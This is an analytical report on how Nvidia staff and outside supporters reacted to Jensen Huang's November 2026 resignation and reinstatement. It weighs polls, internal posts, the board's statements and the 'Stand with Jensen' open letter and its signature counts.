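# How Nvidia employees reacted to Jensen Huang's resignation and reinstatement in November 2026

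## Huang's resignation and what employees were told, 8 to 12 November 2026

Nvidia, based in Santa Clara, California, designs the processors that run much of the world's artificial intelligence. In November 2026 it had a market value of roughly $4 trillion. Evertiq's *Open letter demands Nvidia's board bring back Jensen Huang* (2026) gives its workforce as roughly 42,000. Jensen Huang co-founded the company and led it for 33 years. On 12 November 2026 Nvidia announced that he had resigned as president, chief executive and director, after two weeks of press reports about his private relationships and a suspected Chinese intelligence operation. Employees pressed the board to bring him back, and on 23 November Nvidia announced that the board had reinstated him.

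### Nvidia under Huang

Even an engineer several levels below Huang could have some direct contact with him, which is rare in a company of Nvidia's size. *Whatever. I don’t care* (2026), Bloomberg's account of his last days in office, published in The Straits Times, put the number of executives who reported directly to him at around 60, an unusually large number. Employees throughout the company emailed him their five top priorities, which he used to check that they were working on what he thought mattered. He normally answered at once, at any hour. He also took an interest in the pay of quite junior staff.

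The board was also centred on Huang. Nick Patience, an industry analyst, noted that until 12 November Nvidia had no board chair, only a lead independent director, and that the chief executive set the agenda for board meetings. *Jensen Huang’s fate hangs on Nvidia’s board after overnight meeting* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that all of the 11 directors except Huang counted as independent. Formal independence doesn't rule out friendship, however, and Bloomberg described the board as dominated by Huang's long-time investors, business partners and friends. Huang was 63, owned about 3.6% of the shares, and had no succession plan.

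### The press reports and the two messages of 8 November

Patience dates the first *New York Times* story to about a week after Nvidia's Berlin conference of 21 and 22 October. The early reports concerned Huang's ties to an executive at another technology company. According to the reports that Stanciuc summarises, US intelligence agencies believe that she is a Chinese spy who helped arrange shipments of Nvidia chips to Chinese companies. The suspicion is especially serious for Nvidia because the US government restricts exports of its most advanced chips to China. Huang told Bloomberg News that the relationship was like those he had with other Chinese customers and executives, "completely normal and not unusual". He had also been denying to friends and colleagues that he had been unfaithful to his wife since late 2025, when people inside the company first asked him.

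On 6 November the *Financial Times* cited US officials who described the relationship as romantic. According to Bloomberg's account in *The Straits Times*, Tim Teter, Nvidia's general counsel and board secretary, then went to Huang's house to confront him, and Huang confessed. The account doesn't identify its sources for this scene. It says most directors still didn't want to take a public position, and Teter told them they had to act.

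On Sunday 8 November, Nvidia announced in a short public statement that the board was opening an independent investigation because of reports that Huang had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort". A committee of independent directors would oversee it with help from outside lawyers. The directors wrote that they had no reason to believe that national security or Nvidia's secrets had been compromised, though the inquiry would look at all available information. They added that Huang supported the review, and that the board "has confidence in Jensen and his leadership team". The statement did not mention an affair. Someone who read only this statement would have thought that Huang was the possible victim of a spying operation and that his job was secure.

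Huang addressed the affair in a separate email to all employees the same day, which Nvidia also published on its website as *A Message to Our Company*. He opened by apologizing to his family and the staff, then wrote, "I was unfaithful to my wife." He took full responsibility, offered no excuse, and asked for privacy for his family. He told his colleagues, the board, partners and shareholders "you deserve better from me" and promised to work to regain their confidence. On the national security reports, he said only that he supported the investigation and would "cooperate fully". He described himself as fully committed to Nvidia and gave no hint that he expected to leave.

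In the email, Huang admitted infidelity but didn't name anyone or say whether he meant one relationship or several, or whether any of them involved an employee. Much of the later coverage makes the admission sound broader than it was. Journalists inferred that he meant the relationship in the *Financial Times* story, which is very probably right given the confession to Teter that Bloomberg describes.

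The public evidence for the suspicion of spying was much weaker. It consisted of news reports of what US officials and intelligence agencies believed, and the suspicion remained an allegation. Even if it were true, it wouldn't show that Huang knew or that he gave anything away. The board's assurance that it had no reason to think secrets had leaked is some evidence against a leak, but not much, because the directors gave it on the day they opened the inquiry, before anyone had investigated. Nvidia did not announce until 10 November that the independent directors had hired Joon H. Kim, a former acting US attorney for the Southern District of New York, and his law firm, Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz, to carry out the inquiry.

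### The night of 11 November

On Wednesday 11 November, *The New York Times* reported a second relationship, with an Nvidia vice-president who reported directly to Huang. The newspaper cited five unnamed people who had worked at the company. According to Stanciuc, when a reporter asked Huang about it by phone, he replied, "I don't think you should be talking to me directly," and hung up. Neither Nvidia nor the executive responded to requests for comment. When the board met that evening, Huang had neither confirmed nor denied the relationship in public.

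*The Wall Street Journal* reported the same day that Nvidia was preparing to remove Huang. The shares fell more than 8% in after-hours trading. Stanciuc calculated that, if the fall held, the company would have lost roughly $600 billion in market value since the investigation opened three days before. The directors met remotely late into the night, and no decision became public before morning.

Nvidia's *Form 8-K* (2026), the notice that a listed American company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission after a major event, says that on 11 November the board "accepted the resignation" of Huang from all three of his posts, effective immediately. Two copies of the Bloomberg article differ on when Huang gave in. The Straits Times copy says 12 November, while Deccan Chronicle's *‘I’m a Piece of Sh--’* (2026) says "late Wednesday night", which was the 11th and agrees with the filing.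 Employees and the public learned of the resignation on the 12th, the date from which the 11 days until his return are usually counted.

Nvidia described the event throughout as a resignation. Formally, Huang gave up the post and the board accepted; it did not dismiss him. Stanciuc explains that the company's bylaws allowed a majority of the 11 directors to dismiss the chief executive with or without cause. But Delaware law, which governs Nvidia, generally leaves the removal of a director to the shareholders, and Huang also had a seat on the board. His resignation from all his posts ended both roles in one night and spared the directors a recorded vote to fire a founder.

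Huang's resignation seems to have been largely involuntary. According to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, the board gave him no choice but to resign and cut all ties with the company. He had fought for weeks to keep the job, but now he gave in without conditions. A person familiar with the situation told Bloomberg that Huang had lost his usual take-charge manner and had begun to use phrases like "whatever" and "I don't care". Others who had spoken to him in those days said he was harshly critical of himself. Bloomberg couldn't reach Huang for comment.

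This is the fullest description of the meeting from the days just after it. Outlets such as Tom's Hardware repeated it, but Tom's Hardware's *‘Broken and shattered’ Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang surrendered during resignation meeting* also relies on Bloomberg, so it is not independent confirmation. The account describes how Huang looked to "the people in the room", although the directors had assembled remotely. Perhaps some people were with him, or the phrase is a figure of speech. The claim that he had no real choice is easier to believe than the details of his mood, because it fits the *Journal*'s report, earlier the same day, that he was about to be removed. But the article does not give a vote count, what the directors said to him, or which of the allegations they put to him.

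### What the company told its staff on 12 November

Nvidia's public announcement, "NVIDIA Announces CEO Transition", came out on Thursday morning and named Colette Kress as interim chief executive. She kept her role as chief financial officer, which she had held since joining Nvidia in September 2013 after nearly 25 years in finance jobs at technology companies including Cisco and Microsoft. Harvey Jones, a venture investor and former chief executive of Synopsys who had sat on Nvidia's board since 1993, became its first chair. The board would look inside and outside the company for a permanent chief executive. Employees who read the announcement had good reason to think that Huang's departure was final.

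The board thanked Huang for his "immeasurable contributions" but gave no reason for his resignation. The directors didn't mention the investigation they had opened four days earlier, the reported relationships, or the confidence they had expressed in him on the Sunday. Daily Pioneer's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* (2026) and Evertiq both noted the omission. The announcement also had no quotation from Huang, as Martin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*. The regulatory filing gives the dates and appointments but no explanation.

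Employees also got two internal messages. 杨 (2026), in *英伟达首任董事会主席哈维 · 琼斯发表内部信*, published the memo from Jones in Chinese translation, from a copy that Reuters had obtained. Jones told staff that Huang had resigned, that Kress would stand in, that a search had begun and that he was now chair. He praised Kress's understanding of the business, called Huang's contributions profound, wrote that the board felt its responsibility deeply, and thanked employees for their dedication. The memo is close to the press release in content, and in places in wording. Jones gave no reason for the resignation and did not mention the investigation.

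Kress's email was warmer. She wrote that she believed in the company and "in each of you", and she acknowledged "an extraordinarily difficult period". The passages that Bloomberg quoted contain only thanks and reassurance. Gestión's *Salen a la luz los memorandos de los líderes de Nvidia* (2026) introduced the two memos as an explanation of the changes, which is fair if the changes are the new appointments. But neither Jones's memo nor the published parts of Kress's email explained why Huang had gone, which most employees presumably wanted to know.

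Kress did promise that leaders would speak to staff in the coming days, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'An Extraordinarily Difficult Period'*, and that the whole company would meet on 18 November, six days later. A communications executive quoted in *Nvidia staff wait 6 days for an all-hands after Jensen Huang's exit* (Lake, 2026) said this was "too long to wait", even if Kress didn't yet have every answer. The wait looked a little worse because Nvidia had already scheduled its quarterly results and a call with financial analysts for 17 November, so the analysts would get to question the interim chief executive a day before the staff meeting.

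The directors may have had good reasons to say so little. An investigation with national security implications was under way, government inquiries were possible, and at least one other employee's private life was involved. Lawyers tend to advise silence in such circumstances. But on 8 November the directors had told staff that there was an investigation and that they trusted Huang, and by 12 November they would no longer say even that there was an investigation.

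Patience overstated that reversal by writing that the board had promised four days earlier that Huang would carry on "without interruption". The phrase comes from the release of 12 November, where Jones applied it to Nvidia's operations, customer commitments and product plans. On 8 November the board expressed confidence but made no promise about how long Huang would stay. Even so, the company's own words don't readily explain the reversal. If Bloomberg has the order of events right, Huang had already confessed to Teter when the directors declared their confidence, and his email admitting infidelity went out the same day. The suspicion of spying was public too, so neither the infidelity nor the suspicion can have been news to the board on the 11th.

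The report about an executive who worked directly under Huang was new, at least in public. A chief executive has power over a direct subordinate's pay and prospects, so a relationship with one raises a conflict of interest that an affair outside the company does not. The report would also have given the directors grounds to ask whether Huang had told them everything on the Sunday. When they reinstated him, they said they were satisfied with his "candor", which suggests that they had doubted it. In Bloomberg's account, too, the board moved quickly only after the second report. That report seems the most likely reason the board acted, but this is an inference, and the directors may have known things on 11 November that have not come out. They probably did not learn such things from the investigation, since its lead lawyer had been publicly in place for only a day.

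Employees knew a good deal by 12 November, most of it from newspapers. Huang had admitted infidelity to them and promised to stay and make amends. The board had told them first that it trusted him, and then that he had left. *NVIDIA Staff Rally For Jensen's Return In Internal Post Topping 1,600 Comments* (Lilly, 2026) reports that by 13 November an internal post asking the directors to take account of employee opinion had drawn more than 1,600 comments.

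## What employees said inside the company, for and against his return

### The poll taken before he resigned

The first figures on staff opinion predate the resignation. Blind, an app where people with a work email address post and answer polls anonymously, asked 232 Nvidia employees about Huang's future. Mark (2026) reported on 11 November, in *88% of Nvidia employees want Jensen Huang to stay*, that 88% wanted him to stay, 11% wanted him to resign voluntarily and 1% wanted the board to remove him.

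Mark, a blogger, gives neither the dates of the poll nor the exact question. The poll must have closed by 11 November, because *88%輝達員工挺黃仁勳留任！* (唐, 2026), which the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN published at 15:13 Taipei time on 12 November, gives the same figures. That was 23:13 on the 11th in California, hours before Nvidia announced that Huang had gone. Most respondents had probably also not read about his reported relationship with a vice-president who answered to him, because *The New York Times* published that story only on the 11th and Mark added it to his headline as an update. They were judging a chief executive who had admitted being unfaithful to his wife and who might have been the target of a spying operation.

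About 204 respondents favored keeping Huang, 26 favored a voluntary resignation and 2 favored dismissal. These respondents made up about 0.6% of a workforce of 42,000. The standard margin of error for a sample this size is about 4 percentage points either way (1.96 × √(0.88 × 0.12 / 232)), but it means very little here because it assumes a random sample, and these respondents already used Blind and chose to answer.

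The 88% poll result is fair evidence that most employees wanted Huang to stay as of about 10 November, but it is a poor guide to the size of that majority. If his supporters were twice as likely to answer as everyone else, 88% of responses would correspond to about 79% of the workforce. An evenly divided workforce would produce the same result only if supporters answered at about seven times the rate of the others, which seems unlikely.

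Mark's headline that "just 1%" wanted him removed understates the opposition, because another 11% wanted him to resign. He did so on 12 November, officially by his own choice.

Some later coverage treated Blind's poll as if it had asked about Huang's return, although the poll took place before he left. On 16 November, *NVIDIA : 88 % des employés souhaitent le retour de Jensen Huang* (Schmurz, 2026) presented the 88% as employees who wanted him back. An employee who wanted him to stay on the 10th might well have opposed his return after further reports about relationships with staff. Others may have come to support him because they disliked how the board had acted.

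Huang had been unusually popular before the scandal. NVIDIA (2026) announced earlier in the year that Glassdoor, a website where employees review their employers, had ranked him first among chief executives, with 99% approval. The difference between that 99% and the later 88% doesn't measure how much support he lost because of the scandal, since Glassdoor's reviewers also choose to take part, and approving of a manager's work is different from wanting to keep him after a scandal.

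### The suggestion-box post

Nvidia has an internal "suggestion box" where employees can post proposals and comment on them. Some time before Huang resigned, a longtime engineer used it to write to the board. WIRED reviewed the post and other internal messages, and Slashdot's *Nvidia Employees Petition For Jensen Huang's Return* (2026) quotes WIRED's report at length.

The engineer asked the directors to consider employee sentiment before acting, by sharing the findings of their investigation with employees and formally asking for their views "about Jensen's continuing as our CEO." An employee who wanted Huang gone could have supported all of these procedural requests, although the engineer presumably expected a consultation to favour Huang.

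Huang left before the directors had done any of this. Employees kept commenting under the post after he left, and according to WIRED, "several" of the more than 1,600 comments asked the board to find a way to bring him back. "If you believe in the mission, bring back THE boss," one employee wrote anonymously.

As other outlets retold the story, the "several" comments calling for his return became a larger share. Kanchwala's *Nvidia Employees Demand Jensen Huang's Return As CEO Hours After Resignation* describes the 1,600 comments as "mostly favouring his return". The summary of Lilly's article for the website HotHardware counts all of them as calls for his return, though the article itself says only "many". *Nvidia staff push board to reinstate Jensen Huang following resignation*, in The Jerusalem Post, presents the one anonymous comment about the boss as a slogan employees used to demand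 his immediate reinstatement.

None of these articles gives a count of the comments for and against his return. "Mostly" may be right, since a reporter who had read only part of a very long thread might have written "several" to be safe. The total also includes any comments employees wrote before the resignation, when there was no return to ask for. Even if every comment had come from a different person, which is unlikely in a heated thread, the commenters would have been under 4% of the staff.

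凤凰网's *英伟达宣布黄仁勋辞任CEO，员工内网投票超97%希望其留任* (2026), based partly on the Chinese news site's own interviews with Nvidia employees, reports that staff also organised a poll on the company's internal network, and that more than 97% of those who took part wanted Huang to stay. The article doesn't give the number of participants, so the percentage is nearly impossible to interpret. It dates the vote to a few hours after the resignation but describes it as being about whether he should stay in office, while the headline on the page refers to a wish for his return. The reporter cautions that no statistic proves that all employees agreed, and that 1,600 comments are not a formal vote.

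Blind provided a better measure of opinion a week after the resignation. It used its own AI tool to analyse 627 public posts that 531 Nvidia employees wrote between 12 and 16 November. *엔비디아 직원 56% “젠슨 황 복귀 원해”... 차기 CEO 후임 1순위는?* (김, 2026) reports that 56% wanted Huang back, 24% wanted the board to promote an internal executive who would carry on his vision, and 20% preferred an outsider.

The gap between 56% and 88% does not establish that support collapsed, because the two figures come from different methods. The poll asked people to pick one of three answers, while the analysis used a program to sort whatever they had written. 김 also describes the 24% as favouring promotion from within if Huang could not return, so some of them may have wanted him back too. Still, the analysis covers more than twice as many people as the poll, all of them writing after he had left, and it shows a much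 less united staff than the 97% figure does.

### Support under employees' own names

One employee emailed the whole company to demand transparency about Huang's exit. The writer expressed support for Huang, "not because I believe any person is infallible", and objected to the idea that being fair meant keeping a distance from a leader who had meant so much to them. Near the end, the writer said that if America failed the man who had helped build its future, "then this world does not deserve Jensen Huang."

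About two dozen Nvidia employees posted in support of Huang on LinkedIn, where people normally use their own names and list their employers, in the hours after he resigned. One called their faith in his leadership unwavering. WIRED looked for employee posts supporting the resignation over the same hours and found none.

The absence of such posts is weak evidence of what employees thought. The two dozen people whose posts WIRED counted make up about 0.06% of Nvidia's staff. Employees also risked little by praising a popular founder on the day he left, whereas applauding his departure under their own names, in front of colleagues who admired him and managers he had promoted, could have damaged their careers, particularly if he came back. More than 7,500 people who signed the open letter to the board said they were current employees, but Evertiq notes that nobody could verify the signatures.

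Nader Khalil, a director of developer technology (a management post, not a board seat), wrote to the board to argue for Huang's reinstatement. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia Board Warned of ‘Irreplaceable’ Talent Loss in Employee Letter* (2026) reports that he also sent the letter to Huang's roughly 60 direct reports, in effect the whole senior management. Khalil warned that irreplaceable "talent at Nvidia is now contemplating departing", as quoted in Borja's *Nvidia employee warns of 'irreplaceable' talent exodus if Jensen Huang not reinstated* (2026).

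Khalil also called Huang's global connections a strategic advantage, described him as uniquely qualified, and argued that his leadership was critical to American dominance in AI, according to Коммерсантъ's *Директор Nvidia Халил* (2026), which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report. Directors, who answer to shareholders, could use these arguments and repeat them in Washington. Khalil wanted Huang back, and his warning about departures was a second-hand account of people who were thinking about leaving. 宋 (2026), in *英伟达技术总监致信董事会*, noted on 18 November that there was no evidence of a mass exodus. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia engineer leaves company over lack of transparency around Jensen Huang’s exit* reports that one robotics engineer had publicly quit.

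### The reasons supporters gave

Many supporters accepted that Huang had done wrong. "We are all humans and can make mistakes," one commenter wrote in the suggestion box, adding that he had done many good things and needed a second chance. This argument for forgiveness applies more easily to an affair outside the company than to a relationship with a subordinate.

Employees who thought the decision was unfair said the board had acted too early. Many employees had expected it to finish its investigation before making any big change. Their complaint was reasonable given what they had been told. But the investigation concerned a foreign intelligence operation, and the directors didn't need to wait for its findings if they had decided that Huang had to go because of a relationship with someone who reported to him. Employees could not judge whether that was so, because the board gave no reason.

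Others were afraid for the company. An employee who had been there for a couple of years told WIRED that "Nvidia is Nvidia because of Jensen", that it would eventually suffer without him, and that the wish for his return seemed widespread. On Blind, support for other executives was far lower. With support for Huang set at 100, Ian Buck, the vice-president who led the development of CUDA, Nvidia's software platform for general computing on its chips, scored 27. Rene Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm and a former Nvidia executive, scored 4.5, and Colette Kress, who was then running the company, scored 4.0. A data analyst at Blind told 김 that the support for Huang came from anxiety that nobody could replace his abilities. That is the analyst's interpretation of anonymous posts, but it is consistent with the scores and with Nvidia's lack of a succession plan.

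Some Chinese employees told 凤凰网 they feared that a new chief executive might try to prove loyalty to the United States at the expense of Chinese staff and Nvidia's business in China. Google and Microsoft had already cut back related operations under geopolitical pressure. One employee in China expected the business there to suffer and was preparing to look for another job. But staff chat groups in China were quiet, while employees abroad argued in theirs about whether the allegations were true and whether they could ask the company to bring Huang back. Staff in China may have thought it wiser to write nothing because the allegations were about Chinese espionage.

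Employees also repeatedly expressed affection for Huang. Those in China remembered his visit in January 2024, when he wore a flowered folk waistcoat, danced with them at the company's annual party and hosted the prize draw. In the United States, Kabas interviewed an engineer with 18 years at Nvidia, under the pseudonym Sandy, for *Affairs shattered Huang’s ‘cult of personality’ within Nvidia, current employees say*. Sandy credited Huang with generous health benefits, including support for adoption and fertility treatment. Julie Shapiro, who left in late 2025 after eight years as an engineer, told Kabas that he had seemed to care about his employees.

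How much money influenced employees is harder to judge. 唐 reports that Shay Boloor, chief market strategist at the research firm Futurum Equities, thought it would be outrageous to drive out someone who had made so many employees millionaires. Boloor doesn't work for Nvidia, and one person quoted by 凤凰网 called the fall in the share price the least of their concerns. But employees in the same article also recalled that Nvidia kept its staff and gave them shares in 2022, when other technology companies were laying people off. Much of their wealth depended on the share price, which had fallen sharply at the news that Huang might leave. That probably influenced them, though people don't usually give such a reason when they plead for a colleague.

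All these are reasons to want Huang back. The companywide email combined them with a demand for an explanation, but the board could have told employees why he had gone and what the investigators had found without reinstating him, or reinstated him without explaining anything. Someone who thought he deserved to lose his job also had reason to want to know whether the directors had acted on the relationships, the intelligence inquiry or the falling share price. When reporters counted everyone who complained about the lack of transparency as a supporter of his return, they overstated that support by an amount nobody can now work out.

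### Employees who did not want him back

On 15 November, three days after the resignation, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk signs petition to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia CEO* noted in its headline that not all Nvidia employees supported his return. Most of the opponents' published words come from a later WIRED report, quoted in Landymore (2026). Landymore's article is openly hostile to Huang, including in its title, but the quotations can be read separately from its commentary.

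Their main objection concerned standards at work. Before the reinstatement, one employee wrote on an internal platform that everyone agreed there had been mistakes and that "the question is what we are ready to forgive". This employee was unsure about working at "a place where such affairs are not taken extremely seriously." Another wrote that if Huang came back, "I'm not doing any HR trainings ever again." Companies commonly use such training to teach managers to avoid or disclose relationships with subordinates, and staff will find it hard to take that rule seriously if the chief executive can break it and keep his job. By then the objection also had stronger grounds than at the time of the Blind poll, because Slashdot had carried a report on 12 November of a relationship with a second employee.

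In the week before Huang's return, Jason Sequeira, an engineering leader at Nvidia, presented both sides of the debate under his own name on LinkedIn. One view was that Huang's contributions had earned him another chance, and the other was that "making exceptions for powerful leaders sets a dangerous precedent". "I don't have a clear answer," he concluded. Sequeira did not oppose Huang's return, but his post was still unusual enough for WIRED to single out.

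Employees also complained about how Huang treated people. After the reinstatement, an anonymous engineer told Yahoo Finance that it was "the worst outcome", because the company had already suffered the damage of his departure and the staff were "still saddled with working for a jerk". *The New York Times* had reported on 20 November that Huang humiliated employees in front of their colleagues. A software engineer with more than ten years at Nvidia, using the pseudonym Eddie, told Kabas of secondhand allegations that Huang threw objects at people in meetings. Landymore also reports resentment that Huang's daughter Madison holds a senior post.

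The three current employees and Shapiro, whom Kabas interviewed after the reinstatement, are hard to classify as supporters or opponents. Eddie had "loved, loved, loved" working at Nvidia for most of their time there. Alex, another engineer quoted under a pseudonym, had noticed early on a "weird amount of reverence" for Huang. One employee would have admitted even before the scandal that there was a certain cult of personality around Huang, but had not expected him to be "this bulletproof". They describe something closer to disillusionment than to a campaign against him, which may be one reason no petition against his return appears in these accounts.

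Fear may also have discouraged employees from criticizing Huang openly. Kabas gave the current employees pseudonyms because they were afraid of reprisals at work. Employees liked that Huang dealt directly with junior staff, but the same habit would make an open critic nervous. From 12 to 23 November he had no formal power over anyone at Nvidia, but the executives he had chosen were still in charge, and he might return. Landymore also points to the company's language of "one team" and a "big super family", which makes it harder to question Huang. But anonymity alone doesn't prove that employees feared him. The supporter who spoke to WIRED also stayed anonymous, because they didn't have permission to talk to the press.

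Landymore also claims that there is certainly more discontent than outsiders can see. That may be true, but employees' silence doesn't prove it, since they also keep quiet when they are content, busy or undecided. WIRED itself concluded that it was hard to tell how common the feeling was. The anonymous figures are the best guide because fear should distort them least. In the Blind poll, taken before the reports about relationships with staff, about 12% wanted Huang out. In Blind's later analysis, 72% of mentions of him were positive, and the remaining 28% would include neutral remarks as well as hostile ones.

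## The public letter asking the board to reinstate Huang

The largest count of employee support came from a website outside the company, Stand with Jensen. By the day after the resignation, it was collecting signatures for an open letter asking the board to reinstate Huang while investigators established the facts. Anyone could sign the letter, unlike the suggestion-box post that Slashdot described, and about 19 in 20 signers were not registered as current employees.

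### The organisers

The organisers did not give their names. According to Evertiq, they described the campaign as an independent initiative by current and former Nvidia employees, partners and shareholders, and said that neither Nvidia nor Huang endorsed it. Fathima Zahra H adds in *Elon Musk and over 43,000 sign open letter seeking Jensen Huang's return* that volunteers ran the site.

Employees who publicly criticise their own board have good reason to stay anonymous, but the organisers' anonymity means outsiders can't check how many of them worked at Nvidia, or whether any did. The letter is fair evidence of what many people were willing to sign, but it may not reflect what Nvidia's staff would have written themselves. The organisers' anonymity was also a little awkward because they were demanding openness from the directors.

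The claim that Huang did not endorse the letter also comes from the campaign itself. An AFP story in The Straits Times, *Musk, Uber co-founder join call for Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia* (2026), cites a *Financial Times* report that he had discussed a possible return with people close to him, but AFP does not connect those conversations with the letter.

### What the organisers asked for

The letter's organisers wanted the board to reinstate Huang during the investigation unless it could show that his departure was in Nvidia's best interests, a condition most headlines left out. *Over 132,000 sign petition demanding Jensen Huang’s reinstatement at NVIDIA* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes the required proof as "clear evidence".

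This condition put the burden of proof on the directors, who normally have none because Nvidia's bylaws let them dismiss a chief executive without cause. Lilly (2026) suggests in *Call It A Comeback?* that the fall in Nvidia's share price made the condition harder to meet. The fall suggests that investors valued Huang, but some of it came on the evening of 11 November, when they were also reading about a second relationship, so losing him may not explain all of it.

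The directors could also have cited pressure from Washington. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 15 November that Nvidia needed "a dramatic shake-up" and should look outside the company for its next chief executive, according to The Straits Times. He also wanted Nvidia to explain whether it had knowingly ignored the smuggling of its chips to China. Nvidia needs export licences, so it had to take such a threat seriously, and a director could reasonably have thought that Huang's return would make it worse.

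The organisers also wanted the board to disclose the scope, independence and expected timetable of the outside investigation, which, in a passage Lilly quotes, they acknowledge "has been announced but has not yet concluded." Some reports instead described this as a request to start an investigation. Fathima Zahra H lists "launching an independent investigation" among the demands, and EconoTimes' *Musk Joins Petition Urging Nvidia to Restore Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026) also says the letter asks for one.

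Disclosure would have done the board little harm. It had already named the lawyers but had not said whether they would investigate relationships with employees as well as the suspected spying, or when they would finish. The question about independence was also fair, though any bias from the directors' friendships with Huang would presumably have favoured him.

The letter also asked the board to let Huang respond before making a final decision, as if his departure were still provisional, although the directors had already accepted his resignation and begun looking for a successor. Bloomberg reported that he took part in the meeting at which he gave up his posts, so he had already had some opportunity to speak. It is not public how much the directors had told him about the allegations beforehand.

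Finally, the organisers wanted the board to explain its concerns publicly and publish the evidence behind them. It was reasonable to ask for an explanation, but the evidence was more difficult to publish because it might include intelligence material and details of other people's private lives. Publishing it could also have hurt Huang. The directors could have stated their concern in a sentence or two and kept the evidence private.

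The letter's reported demands did not include a threat to resign, whereas most OpenAI employees signed a letter in November 2023 that made one. Nvidia had not commented on the letter to its board by 15 November.

### How many people signed

The earliest detailed count of signatures, in Fathima Zahra H's article of 14 November, was a little over 43,000. Inquisitr's *Huang return petition counts Musk among 115,000-plus signers, TechCrunch reports* (2026) cites a *New York Times* figure of just under 100,000 for that Saturday morning. By the afternoon, the total was more than 110,000 according to The Korea Daily's *Jensen Huang* (2026), and more than 115,000 according to the TechCrunch report that Inquisitr summarises. AFP reported more than 158,000 on the 15th.

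Reports on Monday 16 November give slightly different signature counts, presumably because reporters checked the counter at different times. TechRadar's *'Stand with Jensen' petition calling for return of Huang as Nvidia's CEO* gives 175,000, Al Jazeera had 177,000 according to EconoTimes, and Lilly reports more than 179,000 that morning.

Four of the reports break down the total by the affiliation each signer chose. The last column shows the employee count divided by Nvidia's workforce of roughly 42,000.

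| Date of report | Source | All signers | Current employees | Former employees | Shareholders | Employees as share of workforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 November | Fathima Zahra H | over 43,000 | 2,980 | 454 | 24,097 | 7% |
| 14 November | Inquisitr | over 115,000 | 5,965 | 1,108 | 63,063 | 14% |
| 15 November | The New Indian Express | 133,326 | 6,667 | 1,251 | 72,265 | 16% |
| 15 November | Evertiq | over 150,000 | over 7,500 | 1,400 | over 80,000 | 18% |

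More than half of the signers called themselves shareholders, and only about 5% called themselves current employees. Most of the rest were general supporters, and The New Indian Express counted 53,143 of them. The number of employees still attracted attention because it was so large relative to the size of the company.

The campaign estimated that about 18% of Nvidia's staff had signed, based on 7,500 signatures and a workforce of 42,000. Five days later, the Hindustan Times headline *Colette Kress's leadership under strain as 10,000 ‘employees’ seek Jensen Huang's return* (2026) gave a higher figure, which would be about 24% of the workforce. The newspaper put "employees" in quotation marks and attributed the number to an unnamed report, so the figure deserves less weight than a reading of the website's counter. It is still plausible if signing continued at a slower rate after the first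 weekend.

### What the employee figures are worth

Both percentages count everyone who claimed to work at Nvidia as an employee, but the site said it had not verified anyone's affiliation. So many outsiders signed that false claims by even a small proportion of them would have greatly inflated the employee count.

If 1% of the outsiders among 150,000 signers had registered as employees, as a joke or to help the cause, they would account for about 1,440 of the 7,500 names, leaving 6,060 real employees, or 14% of the workforce. At 2.5%, only about 3,850 of the names would be genuine, or 9% of the workforce. Both rates are hypothetical, since there is no evidence of how many people lied. Duplicate signatures could also have inflated the figures.

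The employee count could also be too low. The four categories in The New Indian Express's report add up exactly to the total, so the site apparently counted each signer in only one category. Nvidia gives its employees shares, so a nervous employee could truthfully have signed as a shareholder. Other employees may have signed as ordinary supporters.

Even if a substantial number of signers falsely claimed to work at Nvidia, thousands of employees probably signed the letter, far more than the 232 in Blind's poll or the two dozen who posted on LinkedIn. But the letter only shows how many people agreed with it, while the poll could also measure disagreement.

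If 18% signed, the other 82% should not be counted as opponents of Huang's return. Some probably hadn't heard of the letter over a single weekend. Others don't sign petitions, or didn't want their names on a public criticism of their employer. Some may have wanted Huang back but disliked the letter's wording or distrusted an anonymously owned website. In Blind's later analysis of employees' posts, 56% wanted him to return. If that held for the whole workforce, roughly two thirds of his supporters had not signed by 15 November.

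A signature also did not necessarily mean firm support for Huang. The letter asked for disclosure and a fair hearing as well as his reinstatement, and people who cared mostly about the first two could not sign for them separately.

### The outside signers

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, was very likely the best-known signer. On 13 November he wrote on X that he was signing a petition to reinstate Huang. Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk backs petition seeking Jensen Huang's Nvidia return* (2026) noted that he didn't say whether it involved Nvidia employees, and Tom's Hardware also found it unclear which petition he meant. Evertiq and most other outlets took it to be the Stand with Jensen letter. They are very likely right, since it was the large petition circulating at the time.

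The other signers from the technology industry included Tim Sweeney, chief executive of the video game company Epic Games; Garry Tan, head of the start-up investor Y Combinator; and Amjad Masad of the coding platform Replit. Fathima Zahra H also lists Aidan Gomez, whose company Cohere develops AI models, and Yi He, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. TechRadar adds Tobias Lutke, chief executive of the online shopping company Shopify, and Steve Chen, a co-founder of YouTube.

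Several of these people had a commercial interest in a stable Nvidia. The company controls an estimated 90% of the market for the advanced chips behind major AI projects, according to Inquisitr, so its customers could not easily go elsewhere if production was disrupted. Musk's companies train AI models on large numbers of these chips, and Gomez's company needs similar computing power. Nvidia also finances data centres and start-ups on such a scale that people have nicknamed it "the central bank of AI", according to AFP, which gives investors like Tan another reason to care who runs it. Sweeney's connection is looser, through the graphics cards that people use to play and develop games.

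In a post on 14 November, Musk praised Huang's management of Nvidia's supply chain but warned that "many of those deals were a handshake with Jensen, not a written contract," and that Nvidia would lose at least some of them without him. Evertiq understood him to mean Huang's deals with suppliers. If Nvidia lost some of those deals, it might make fewer chips, and Musk's companies would be among the buyers competing for them.

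Musk gave no examples and was not describing his own contracts, so his claim is hard to assess. If it was true, it gave the directors a practical reason to want Huang back, or at least to keep him available to suppliers. It would also have reflected badly on Huang and the board, because a company worth about $4 trillion should not depend on one man's unwritten agreements. Either way, the remark has no bearing on whether the board treated Huang fairly, since a chief executive deserves the same hearing however well his contracts are documented.

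Travis Kalanick, a co-founder of Uber, also signed. He wrote that Huang had "erred, yes", but that nothing he had done justified "separating him from his company." Kalanick reached this conclusion before the investigation finished, which is hard to reconcile with the letter's request that everyone wait for the facts.

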